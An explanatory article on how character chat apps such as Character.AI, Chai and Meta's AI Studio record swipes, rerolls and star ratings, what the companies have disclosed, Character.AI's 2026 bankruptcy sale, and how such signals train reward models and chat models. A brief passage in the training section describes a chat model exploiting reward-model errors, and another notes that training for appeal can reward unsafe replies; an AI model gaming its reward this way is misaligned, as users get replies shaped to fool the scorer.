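# Message swipes, rerolls and star ratings in character chat apps as preference data

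## What are swipes, rerolls and star ratings, and what does an app record?

In character chat apps, people talk or role-play with AI characters, many of them written by other users. The characters include film heroes, historical figures and comic inventions such as a pizza delivery man. The best-known app, Character.AI, opened to the public in September 2022, ten months after two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) reports that the app had over 20 million monthly users in October 2024, more than half of them aged 24 or younger. Chai Research runs a rival app, Chai. Meta (2024) launched its own version, AI Studio, which let people talk to characters on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web.

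Users of character chat apps can reroll a reply, which means requesting another reply to the same message. Some apps call this a retry or a regeneration. Swiping moves between the alternative replies and generates a new one when none is left. The kept reply is the one from which the user continues the chat, and a discarded reply is one that the user saw and moved past. Some apps also invite users to rate individual replies with stars. The company's servers can record all of these actions. Because the records are evidence about which replies a person liked, developers can use them as preference data to train a model or to decide which model to deploy.

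### Why one message can get many replies

The language model behind a character builds a reply out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bell (2026), in *Social Chatbots and Character*, describes the process as predicting which word is most likely to come next. That is nearly right, but chat software usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and does not always take the likeliest one. Suppose a reply has got as far as "She closes the". The model might give "door" a probability of 60%, "book" 25% and "shutters" 15%, so that about one reply in four continues with the book. The new word then joins the text and shifts the probabilities of everything after it. If x stands for all the text that the model receives before it begins, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the reply, the probability of a whole reply is a product of such steps:

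P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This drawing of tokens is called sampling. A reroll leaves x as it was and repeats the draws.

Role-players can watch this happen in SillyTavern, a program they connect to a language model of their choice. Its manual page *Chatting* describes a panel where the user can click a word in the latest reply to see which other words were possible there, each with its probability. If the user picks one of them, the model regenerates the rest of the reply from that point.

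The x in the formula contains much more than the user's last message. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the context of a reply from one of Meta's characters as a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), then the character's own instructions, then the conversation so far. Creators supplied the character's instructions. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) advised them to describe who the character is, add instructions on how it behaves ("vocabulary from the 1950s", or a limit of one or two sentences), and write example responses for it to mimic.

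On Character.AI, a creator can write a short description, which works as a subtitle, and a greeting that opens the chat. They can also add a long description of up to 500 characters and a definition of up to 32,000. In the sample that Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025, only 33% of characters had a long description and 4% had a definition. For most characters, then, the model has little information beyond a name, a subtitle, a greeting and the chat so far.

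Only the reply a user keeps becomes part of the chat history from which the model generates its next reply. A user who keeps a tender reply and discards a joke has expressed a preference and also made the next reply more likely to be tender.

### The controls and their history

On Character.AI's site in 2023, users could click a right arrow or swipe left to generate a different reply, and click the left arrow to return to earlier versions. They could also rate each reply from one to four stars, then explain the rating by pressing one of three to eleven buttons. A pencil icon let them rewrite the character's words. Character.AI told creators that ratings would slowly influence how a character responded, and Bell, who studied the original website in 2024, found users still giving quality ratings there. The company retired that site in September 2024. Detailed accounts of the stars and reason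 buttons describe the old site, and there is little evidence that either remains in the current app.

PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported in March that Character.AI would limit swipes for free users, citing the cost of running the service. Free users who reached the cap could keep swiping by spending Charms, an in-app currency, and subscribers to the paid plan, c.ai+, would have no cap. Users mentioned a limit of ten swipes a day, though nobody had confirmed it, and some complained that the cap covered all their chats together. A free user with few swipes left may accept a mediocre reply and save the swipe for a terrible one, so a reply that a free user left unswiped in late 2026 is weaker evidence of approval than one left in 2023.

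The model behind the replies has also changed. According to 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*, the company removed several models that users liked and replaced them with a set called PipSqueak 2. In September it announced two more "chat styles" in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026). New chats start on PipSqueak 3, existing chats stay on the style the user had chosen, and PipSqueak 2 remains available in a menu of older styles. Two users who talk to the same character on the same day may therefore be judging different models. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

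The word "swipe" no longer refers only to a finger movement. In SillyTavern, users swipe by clicking a button or pressing the right arrow key. The manual suggests that users who wish they had said something different edit their own message and then swipe for a new reply. The old and new replies then appear as alternatives even though they answer different messages, so a developer would be wrong to compare them as if they answered the same one. The use of "reroll" varies too. SillyTavern's manual applies it to keeping the opening words of a reply and regenerating the rest, while Digi's *Downvoting*, a help page from a companion app, tells users to "reroll and downvote" replies that they do not want.

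Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a simpler version in Chai, a button that regenerates a reply. They use it to compute a retry rate, the share of replies that users asked to regenerate at least once. Chai also asked for star ratings, from one (worst) to four (best), on 5% of replies. On Character.AI the user decided when to rate, so ratings probably skewed towards unusually good or bad replies. Chai's requests would avoid some of that skew if the company picked the 5% at random, though users could still ignore them. The 2023 paper remains the clearest public account of Chai's controls, but it doesn't show which of them the app still has.

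In May 2024, before Meta opened AI Studio, Instagram told people in its AI chats that they could press and hold a message and choose "Good response" or "Bad response". Once the AI Studio characters were live, Nie and colleagues observed users giving explicit feedback, reacting with emojis and regenerating replies. Their table of the signals they experimented with lists a "love" reaction, a thumbs up, a thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but not regeneration. On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped people from creating new characters or editing old ones in AI Studio. Existing characters and chats stayed active, and the company announced no change to the feedback controls.

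### Stated and inferred judgements

Researchers sort these signals into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user states, such as a star rating or a thumbs down. Implicit feedback is a judgement the developer infers from the user's behaviour. For example, a reroll suggests that the reply disappointed the user, and a further message suggests that the user found it good enough to answer.

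Implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings. In a Chai chat of forty replies, the app would request about two ratings, and the user might give neither. But the app records whether the user pressed retry on each of the forty replies.

Stated judgements need interpreting too. Digi advises users to downvote a reply that is out of character, but to upvote one that stays in character and gets a fact wrong, then correct the fact in conversation. A developer who read those upvotes as votes for accuracy would be treating false statements as correct.

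### A worked record

In an invented example, a user plays a traveller lodging with Maren, a lighthouse keeper, and writes that the last ferry leaves at nine. Reply A has three paragraphs about the sea, and the user rerolls. In reply B, the model decides for the user that the traveller misses the boat, and the user rerolls again. In reply C, Maren fetches the traveller's coat, holds on to it a little too long, and asks whether anyone is waiting on the other side. The user gives C four stars and continues for another dozen messages.

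An app could store the shared context once: an account number, the chat up to the message about the ferry, the chat style, and Maren's description as it read that evening. Her name alone would not be enough, because creators may rewrite their characters later. For each reply, the app could then store the text and the following details.

| Field | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of generation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
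| Seconds on screen | 11 | 4 | 19 |
| User asked for another reply | yes | yes | no |
| Star rating | none | none | 4 |
| Kept | no | no | yes |
| User messages sent afterwards | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Chai is known to have stored some of this data. Irvine and colleagues worked with 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. Each entry recorded the turn number, how many more messages the user went on to send, whether the user had asked for a regeneration, and any star rating. They list no field linking a discarded reply to its replacement. To compare the two, a researcher would have to look for entries with the same chat history.

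Other software keeps the alternatives together. Chatbot Manager's *Preload Swipes*, a help page for a third-party browser extension, calls the alternative replies on the server "candidates", one of which is selected. The extension generates up to five of them in the background so the user can swipe without waiting. Its developer warns that a timing error when the user sends a message can make the character continue from a reply other than the one on the screen.

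A stored candidate may be a reply that nobody read, and the wrong reply may be marked as "kept". Bugs can also distort the record. In October, PiunikaWeb (2025) described a Character.AI bug that cut replies off as users swiped, or sent users back to an earlier reply, usually the fourth. If the app logged whichever reply was on screen, it would have recorded some choices that no user made.

With a sound record, a developer can form preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same conversation with one marked as preferred. Maren's record yields two pairs, C over A and C over B, but doesn't show whether the user liked A better than B. The developer can use these pairs, or yes-or-no labels on single replies, to train a reward model, which predicts how well users will receive a reply. Irvine and colleagues define theirs as the probability that a reply is engaging, given the chat before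 it. They tried several stand-ins for "engaging": the user kept writing, did not press retry, or gave enough stars.

The app does not record why the user asked for another reply. Anyone who reads the three replies can guess that A was dull and that B made a decision for the player, but the log records both requests identically, and the user may only have been curious about what else would turn up. Character.AI's old reason buttons would not have helped, because they collected reasons for star ratings, and A and B received none.

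The app also has no record of the replies the model never generated. With just two plausible words at each of fifty points, the model could have produced about a quadrillion different replies to the message about the ferry. The user saw three and chose C over A and B, but might have preferred a fourth.

The record also can't show how the user feels the next day. The user gave the four stars at the moment of reading. By morning they may be looking forward to the next chapter, or may regret having stayed up until two chatting. An app can log whether the person comes back, and Irvine and colleagues measured retention, the share of users who are active again a given number of days after they start. But people return both to things they enjoy and to things they are trying to give up, and a log of visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

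## What have Character.AI and other apps said about training on these signals?

A company that logs stars and rerolls might train a model on them, use them only to count dissatisfied users, or leave them in storage. Character.AI mentioned star ratings in its early guidance to creators. Its founder, and people who have summarised its later documents, used broader terms such as "user data", "feedback" and "interactions", which could include ratings and rerolls or mean only the text of chats.

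### Early statements, 2022 and 2023

By December 2022, Character.AI's users had created more than 350,000 characters. That month, the company corrected people who assumed it was renting a model from OpenAI, announcing that it had trained its own models from scratch and owned "the stack end-to-end". Owning the models made it easier to use feedback, because Character.AI could change their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whenever it liked. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet can rewrite the instructions it sends, but often has little or no power to change the weights.

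The company told creators that four things influenced a character's replies: the attributes the creator wrote, the character's training from conversations "(e.g. star ratings)", the personas users set up for themselves, and the context of the current conversation. It did not explain how star ratings affected replies. It might have trained a model on them, or used them in a score for choosing among candidate replies. The "e.g." suggests that stars were one of several sources of feedback, which may have included rerolls.

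In a September 2023 interview, Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm a16z asked Shazeer, then Character.AI's chief executive, about competitors who built products on open-source models (*Universally Accessible Intelligence*, Shazeer and Wang, 2023). He answered that he loved running a "full stack company" because his team could change every layer of the system and "pull in lots of user data as feedback". He didn't specify the data, or say whether it went into training or only informed his engineers. When Wang asked what "better" meant for an app in which correctness was not always the aim, Shazeer mentioned a bigger and smarter model, voices and faces, and a longer memory, but not ratings.

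a16z, the firm that interviewed him, had made a bolder claim earlier that year when it led Character.AI's first major funding round. In its announcement, it predicted success for companies that could create a "magical data feedback loop" by connecting users' engagement to the underlying model, and said Character.AI was already feeding billions of interactions back into its model. The partner who wrote this was about to join the company's board and may have known how the system worked, but she was also explaining why her firm had invested. The announcement doesn't mention stars, rerolls or a training method. "Engagement" need not mean judgements of replies at all, and could refer to the average of two hours a day that users spent on the app.

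### Other companies' models, and Kaiju

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers use smaller and more carefully chosen data to shape its behaviour, for example to make it stay in character. They would normally use ratings and rerolls in post-training.

In August 2024 Character.AI announced that it would make greater use of other companies' pre-trained models alongside its own. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company said that many more pre-trained models had become available in the previous two years, and that using them would let it put more resources into post-training and new features. The passage doesn't mention user feedback, but the change probably made feedback more valuable, because rivals can start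 from the same base model but can't get data on the choices people make in Character.AI's app.

The company later published a post about Kaiju, a family of models it had built itself, with 13 billion, 34 billion and 110 billion parameters. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarised the post that November. Much of the summary covers ways to produce replies quickly and cheaply. Before releasing a model, the company put it through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. It also used reinforcement learning based on user feedback, in which a model produces replies, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

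Ellis's summary is good evidence that user feedback helped to train the models behind Character.AI's characters, although it is second-hand. Ellis does not specify the feedback, which could have been stars and rerolls or reports of harmful replies. Ellis lists the reinforcement learning as part of a safety and alignment process, which is a slightly strange place for rerolls, because few rerolls are complaints about safety and some users reroll when a reply is too cautious. If the company rewarded the replies that users liked, it was training for appeal, and an appealing reply can be unsafe. The safety label makes more sense if "user feedback" meant reports of harmful content, but then the passage has little to do with swipes.

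Character.AI was also moving away from the Kaiju models, whose training Ellis describes. *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the company had shifted its focus to open-source foundations, meaning models whose weights outsiders can download. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates the public account of Kaiju to the same shift.

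The company could have used its old feedback to train the new models, since a preference pair is just text with a label and developers can train almost any language model on it. But users had chosen among replies from the older models. If Kaiju tended to repeat itself, for instance, many users would have been rejecting repetitive replies, and a new model without that fault would learn less from those choices.

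### What the privacy documents permit

A privacy policy sets out what a company may do with data, which is often more than it actually does. Character.AI's policy was dated 27 August 2025 and later 1 July 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, the policy allows the company to train its models on chat messages, voice recordings and sensitive details that it infers about users. Terms.Law (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the July version and found no opt-out available to all users.

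Software produced both of these readings. ConductAtlas has also withdrawn the clauses it once quoted from the policy, because it could not find those words in any copy it held. Its summary is a rough guide at best. The summary lists data types including chats, voice, location and financial information, but has no separate entry for ratings or rerolls. A lawyer could still argue that a star rating is part of the chat in which the user gave it.

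Character.AI has described its model training on a separate page. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?* (2026), as of June 2026 the company trained its generative models on users' chats by default. Only people in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom had a documented opt-out setting, labeled "Improve the Model for Everyone". Turning it off protected new content but not older chats. Martisiute (2026), in *Character AI Privacy Settings Guide*, looked for the setting and could not find it. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that the company also removed a link to "About our Model Training" from the footer of its Safety Center in June, though the page itself may have stayed up.

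Martisiute notes that after a user opts out, Character.AI may still use their data to improve recommendations, search and safety classifiers, which are models that label content as safe or unsafe. The opt-out covers the training of generative models. A reward model only scores replies, much as a classifier does, so the company could arguably train one on the star ratings of users who had opted out, then use it to train the chat model. It could also count how often these users reroll under two versions of the app and keep the version with fewer rerolls, without training anything on their data. Whether it does either is unknown, but a user who opted out might reasonably think they had ruled out both.

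Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that Character.AI states in its Training Data Documentation that it uses people's interactions to train its models, and acknowledges that the data may contain personal information. Swipes are interactions in the ordinary sense of the word, but the statement would also be true if the company trained only on typed messages.

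### Does a rating change the chat, the character or the model?

A star rating might affect only the rest of the chat in which the user gave it, the character for everyone who talks to it, or the shared model and therefore every character on the app. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

In its guidance to creators, Character.AI listed the context of the conversation separately from training through ratings, and described the effect of feedback as slow. This does not support the idea that stars steer the current chat, though users can easily get that impression. Suppose the user gives four stars to the reply in which Maren holds on to the coat, and her next reply is just as tender. Maren would probably have stayed tender without any stars, because the user kept the first tender reply. To separate the effect of the stars from that of the context, the user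 would have to reroll the next message many times in two copies of the chat, one with four stars on that reply and one with a single star.

The main evidence for the claim about characters is the company's own wording. Taken literally, "Character Training" suggests that each character has its own model, adjusted by that character's ratings. Shazeer's interview makes that hard to believe. When Wang asked him why a single model for many uses was the best approach, he defended it by saying that developers of narrow products are tempted to write rules that don't generalise.

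The number of characters also makes a separate model for each one unlikely. According to a16z, users created 2.7 million characters in about five months. The smallest Kaiju model has 13 billion parameters, which would take up about 13 gigabytes at one byte each. A copy for each of those characters would fill about 35 million gigabytes, and the servers would need to load a different copy whenever a user switched characters. Most copies would also have had very few ratings to train on.

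A single model can still learn different things about different characters, because each character's description is part of the context. If thousands of users rewarded Maren for being gruff, training on their ratings would make gruff replies more likely in her chats, but much less so in chats with a cheerful pizza delivery man. Training changes one set of weights, but how much a reply's probability P(y | x) changes depends on the context x. The training would also affect characters with descriptions similar to Maren's, so other people's lighthouse keepers might become a little ruder.

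This would make the guidance to creators accurate without requiring millions of models, but it is an inference. Character.AI could instead have recorded ratings for each character and used them to choose among candidate replies, which would change what users saw without changing the weights.

The claim about the shared model rests on two second-hand sources, Ellis's summary of the Kaiju post and Jones's report of the training documentation. They mention "user feedback" and "interactions" but not stars or rerolls. Character.AI has therefore linked stars to characters, and has reportedly linked some kind of user feedback to the shared model. That feedback likely included stars, since the company collected them and, on the old site, asked for reasons. The case for rerolls is weaker because the guidance to creators did not mention them.

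### What other apps have disclosed

Character.AI's competitors have disclosed the most. Chai Research has described on its blog how it trains on user feedback, and Meta's researchers have published a detailed account of training on reactions to AI Studio characters.

*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* is a technical post about a chat model whose users produce hundreds of billions of tokens of swipe and vote data every day. If a reply averages 100 tokens, that is at least a billion replies a day. The engineers use the reply a user chooses after swiping as both a training example and a source of reward, and they filter the data heavily because users' preferences are noisy. They also experiment with rewards based on whether a person comes back the next day or the next week. The post doesn't name the app or company, so it can't show what any particular app does.

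The same engineers release a model, collect the logs, train on them separately and then release an updated version. The model does not change while people chat. In a system like theirs, someone who gives a reply one star will see no immediate effect, and may see one only after the next release. That would fit Character.AI's description of slow influence, though Character.AI may organise its training differently.

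Robo Rhythms, a technology site, reports that most companion apps use conversations to improve their AI, either in their own training or by passing the data to outside providers. This is poor evidence that they train on ratings or swipes. A company can train on finished chats without using swipes as comparisons, because discarded replies affect training only if the company stores them and chooses to include them.

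### The bankruptcy sale

After filing for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Character.AI told users in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it was seeking to sell, license or dispose of all or substantially all of its assets. Those assets could include any record of ratings and discarded replies that it still holds.

In November the company picked Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, the models and the users' chats. The LLC offered $10 million and had existed for one day. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backers secret until the judge required it to name them, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

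The two sides signed a contract on 16 November. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the sale depends on the court allowing chats and account data to move to the buyer without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises about the consents it obtained from users lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer commits to no privacy or safety rules after that, although the states had asked for them. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an earlier template for the contract left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

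By late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of Character.AI's user data (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. They also accused the company of breaking a promise to users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The company maintained that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

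Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Accounts belonging to users under 18 and their associated data will not move. Disney is paying $20 million for a separate package that includes a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

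The company does not mention star ratings, swipes or discarded replies in that announcement, but the buyer may still receive them. It needs only the kept replies to let people continue their chats, though a complete copy of the database would also include any discarded replies still stored there. Those would be among the most useful records in the sale for training a model on preferences, because a chat history without them shows which replies users accepted but not which they rejected.

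The sale also includes the AI models and anything they have learned from users, which weakens the protection for minors. Jones points out that deleting a conversation does not by itself remove its traces from a model that trained on it. Likewise, if a fifteen-year-old's star ratings helped to train a model in 2023, leaving the account out of the sale in 2026 does not undo that training. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, had ordered companies to destroy models. In 2022, for example, WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy any models or algorithms they had built with personal information from children under 13.

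To apply a remedy like that, the court would need to know which data went into which model. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where the transferred training data for each model came from and which consents and policies applied. If those records are as complete as the company suggested, they could show whether star ratings and swipes helped train the models that Smirks and Pangs is about to own.

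## How is a swipe or a rating turned into a training signal?

To train a model on ratings and swipes, a developer must first turn each action into a label. The developer also needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts those labels. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. A developer can label each reply on its own (the pointwise method) or in pairs (the pairwise method).

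### Labelling one reply at a time

The pointwise method labels every reply 1 or 0. Irvine and colleagues based one version on rerolls, in which a reply gets 0 if the user asked to regenerate it and 1 otherwise. In the example of Maren the lighthouse keeper, A and B get 0 and C gets 1. In the star version, a reply gets 1 if its rating reached a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. C has four stars, so it gets 1 at any threshold, while A and B have no ratings and are left out of the data.

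The threshold matters because Chai's users were generous, giving four stars in 84.3% of their ratings. A threshold of four stars labels about 16% of rated replies 0. A threshold of two labels only 1.6% of them 0, which singles out the worst replies but leaves few of them to learn from.

The developer then trains a classifier on the labels. This is usually a language model with a new final layer, so that it produces a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. It reads the conversation and the reply and gives p, its estimate of the probability that the label is 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

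loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

Here t is the true label and log is the natural logarithm. Only one of the two terms counts for any reply, because either t or 1 − t is zero. If an untrained classifier gives all three of Maren's replies a p of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 for C and 0.92 for each of A and B. Training reduces the total by raising p for C and lowering it for the other two. Over millions of replies, the classifier learns which kinds of replies users tend to reroll.

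*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same loss to predict whether a reply from Meta's general assistant would get a "love" reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand did, so a classifier could have been right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no reaction. The researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% of the replies were loved. This multiplies the odds of a reaction by about 110, so the classifier's probabilities are far too high for the live product. They can still rank replies correctly, which is all a developer needs to choose between them.

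Retry labels rely on a strong assumption, which Irvine and colleagues state, that a reply was unsatisfactory if the user regenerated it and reasonable otherwise. If Maren's user had been in a hurry and had carried on from reply A, A would have been labelled 1.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model this problem formally for positive signals, such as copying a reply, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. In their model, a signal appears only if the user liked the reply and was disposed to act. Suppose 70% of users would like a reply and 20% are disposed to act, independently of whether they like it. Then 14% like the reply and give a signal, while 56% like it but give none. That 56% is about two-thirds of the 86% who give no signal, so labeling a missing signal as 0 would usually be wrong.

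To correct for this, they train a second classifier that estimates how likely the user was to act. An unmarked reply then counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, in proportions that depend on both classifiers' estimates. They tested this on simulated feedback, not on real chat logs. Rerolls pose the reverse problem, because a reroll suggests dislike and the lack of one is ambiguous evidence of approval.

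### Comparing two replies

The pairwise method uses the two preference pairs in Maren's record, C over A and C over B. It assumes only that this user liked C more than A or B at this point in the story, not that A and B were bad.

The reward model gives each reply a score, r(x, y), where x is the conversation so far and y is the reply. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

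P(C preferred to A | x) = σ(r(x, C) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If C scores 1.2 and A scores 0.2, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the user's choice, here −log 0.73, or 0.31.

Suppose the reward model wrongly gives B a score of 2.0. The predicted probability that the user prefers C to B is then 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises C's score and lowers the other reply's in proportion to one minus the predicted probability. This value is 0.27 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second, so worse predictions lead to larger changes.

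Nie and colleagues trained their main reward models this way, but on comparisons by paid annotators, because they found that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They call one model "pointwise" because it scores each reply separately, although it learns from pairs. The other model reads two replies together and predicts which is better.

Swipes also produce very uneven numbers of pairs per decision. A user who discards twenty replies before keeping one creates twenty pairs from a single decision. If every pair counts equally, the users who swipe most will have the most influence on the reward model. A developer can correct for this by giving each of those twenty pairs a twentieth of the weight.

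The method can work even if some of the user's choices are wrong. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which tailors replies to individual users, assumes only that, on average, people intervene to get a more satisfying reply. If so, individual mistakes should matter less as the data grows. This may be too optimistic, since Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results when they trained models on implicit feedback from chatbot logs.

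### Why the conversation should be the same

Suppose Maren's farewell scene is so moving that any reply in it scores two points higher than it would elsewhere. C's score rises to 3.2 and A's to 2.2, but the difference is still 1 and the probability is still 0.73. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general rule in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a quantity to the scores does not change the predicted preferences if that quantity depends only on x.

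A user's fondness for Maren, generous temperament or good mood therefore cancels out if it affects both replies equally, even if the app has no record of it. Differences that arise between swipes, such as the order in which the replies appeared, still affect the comparison.

Star ratings from different conversations lack this protection because the users, the characters and the points in the story all differ. If Maren's farewell gets four stars from one user and a pizza delivery man's joke gets three from another, the extra star is weak evidence that the farewell was the better reply. Han and colleagues found that "love" reactions clustered in a few kinds of chat, including bonding with the AI, and often came as users were ending a conversation. A classifier trained on such data may give high scores to goodbyes.

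In principle the classifier can allow for context, because its input includes the conversation as well as the reply. If it learned exactly how much a farewell scene adds to ratings, it could add that amount to the score of every reply in the scene and still rank them correctly. But it usually has only one rated reply from each conversation, and tender replies tend to come in tender scenes, so there is little evidence of whether the reply or the scene raised the rating. The classifier also can't distinguish a generous rater from a strict one unless the text gives some clue. Using two replies to the same message, judged by the same person, avoids most of these problems.

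The drawback of training on pairs is that the resulting scores have no fixed zero. If Maren's reply scores 1.2 and the delivery man's scores 0.9, Maren's is not necessarily better, because training never compared the two. Developers often shift the scores to average zero across the data, but that doesn't make them comparable between conversations.

### Choosing and training with the scores

The simplest way for a developer to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The chat model generates N replies to the same message, the reward model scores them, and the app shows the one with the highest score. Suppose that, after more training, the reward model gives A 0.2, B −0.5, C 1.2 and a fourth reply 0.9. The app shows C first, so the user doesn't have to swipe past A and B to reach it.

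Best-of-N sampling does not change the chat model's weights. It only picks from the replies the chat model generates, so the result depends on how many there are. With four replies, there is a 34% chance that at least one falls in the top tenth of what the model could produce, as ranked by the reward model. With sixteen, the chance is 81%. But sixteen replies take four times as much computing as four, and users have to wait while the replies are scored. This delay made it infeasible for Chai Research to test 32 or more.

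Rejection sampling uses the same scores to build training data. Nie and colleagues took a set of real conversations and, for each one, followed these steps:

1. Pick the most suitable model from a pool of candidates.
2. Generate several replies and score them with the reward model.
3. Keep the best reply if its score reaches a fixed threshold, and otherwise keep none.

Meta then fine-tuned the chat model on the selected replies. The tuned model can produce such replies in one attempt, without generating several each time. Some of the models that wrote the replies had 405 billion parameters, although Meta deployed only 70-billion-parameter models in the product. The smaller model could therefore learn from replies that a larger one had written.

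A reward model trained only on pairs has no fixed zero point, so a score of 1 may not mean the same thing in Maren's chat as in the delivery man's. The fixed threshold might then let through mediocre replies in one chat and block good ones in the other. A pointwise classifier's probabilities do have a common scale, but they also depend on the conversation, so farewells may pass the threshold more easily than jokes.

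Users can also select the responses themselves. *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL* describes their swipes as a kind of implicit rejection sampling, which needs no reward model. For Maren, the developer would train on C and ignore A and B. The developer then doesn't have to assume anything about why the user discarded A and B, but the model learns nothing from them.

Reinforcement learning can use the reward model to score the chat model's replies to logged conversations. After each round of training, the reward model scores new replies from the updated chat model, so the replies improve as training goes on. Without safeguards, the training would also exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, if the reward model overrated gestures with coats, the chat model might have Maren clutch a coat in every scene.

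Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a single reply, the quantity that training tries to raise is:

r(x, y) − β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the chat model, with its current weights θ, gives to reply y in conversation x, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives to the same reply. β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over replies generated by the chat model is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

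Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a reply with a score of 1.2 twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, which leaves 0.9. A reply that scores 1.0 and is as likely as before has no penalty, so its total is now higher. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the chat model close to the kinds of reply on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop the chat model from giving only a single high-scoring answer.

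Several algorithms can carry out the training. Nie and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates a group of replies to one conversation and compares each score with the others in the group, so anything the conversation adds to every score cancels here too. They held the earlier conversation fixed and trained the chat model only on the final reply. The model therefore got feedback on where a reply would lead the story only as far as the reward model could predict it. Han and colleagues had their chat model generate four replies at a time and trained it on the best one, and they combined this with a KL penalty and separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

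Besides the penalty, developers can use early stopping as a safeguard. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes training a model for the character chat app Talkie with signals, including regenerations and likes, from annotators who use the app as stand-ins for ordinary users. MiniMax monitors the variety of the model's replies and stops training when it drops sharply. In its experiments, the model often began to overfit by the second pass through the data.

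### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains the chat model on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no need to generate new replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the penalised objective above. If the chat model could maximise that objective perfectly, the result would be:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words, the ideal model π* starts from the reference model and makes each reply more or less likely according to its score. Z(x) is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the equation can be rearranged to give the score:

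r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the conversation. When the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reply's score from another's, it cancels, just as the moving farewell scene did. What remains can be calculated from the chat model and the reference model alone, which gives the DPO loss:

L = −E [ log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ) ]

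- E is the average over all the preference pairs in the data.
- x is the conversation up to the reply, including the character's description.
- y_w is the preferred reply (w for "win") and y_l the other one (l for "lose"). For Maren, y_w is C and y_l is A or B.
- π_θ is the chat model in training, and θ is its weights.
- π_ref is the reference model, whose weights stay fixed.
- β sets how strongly the loss holds the chat model to the reference model.
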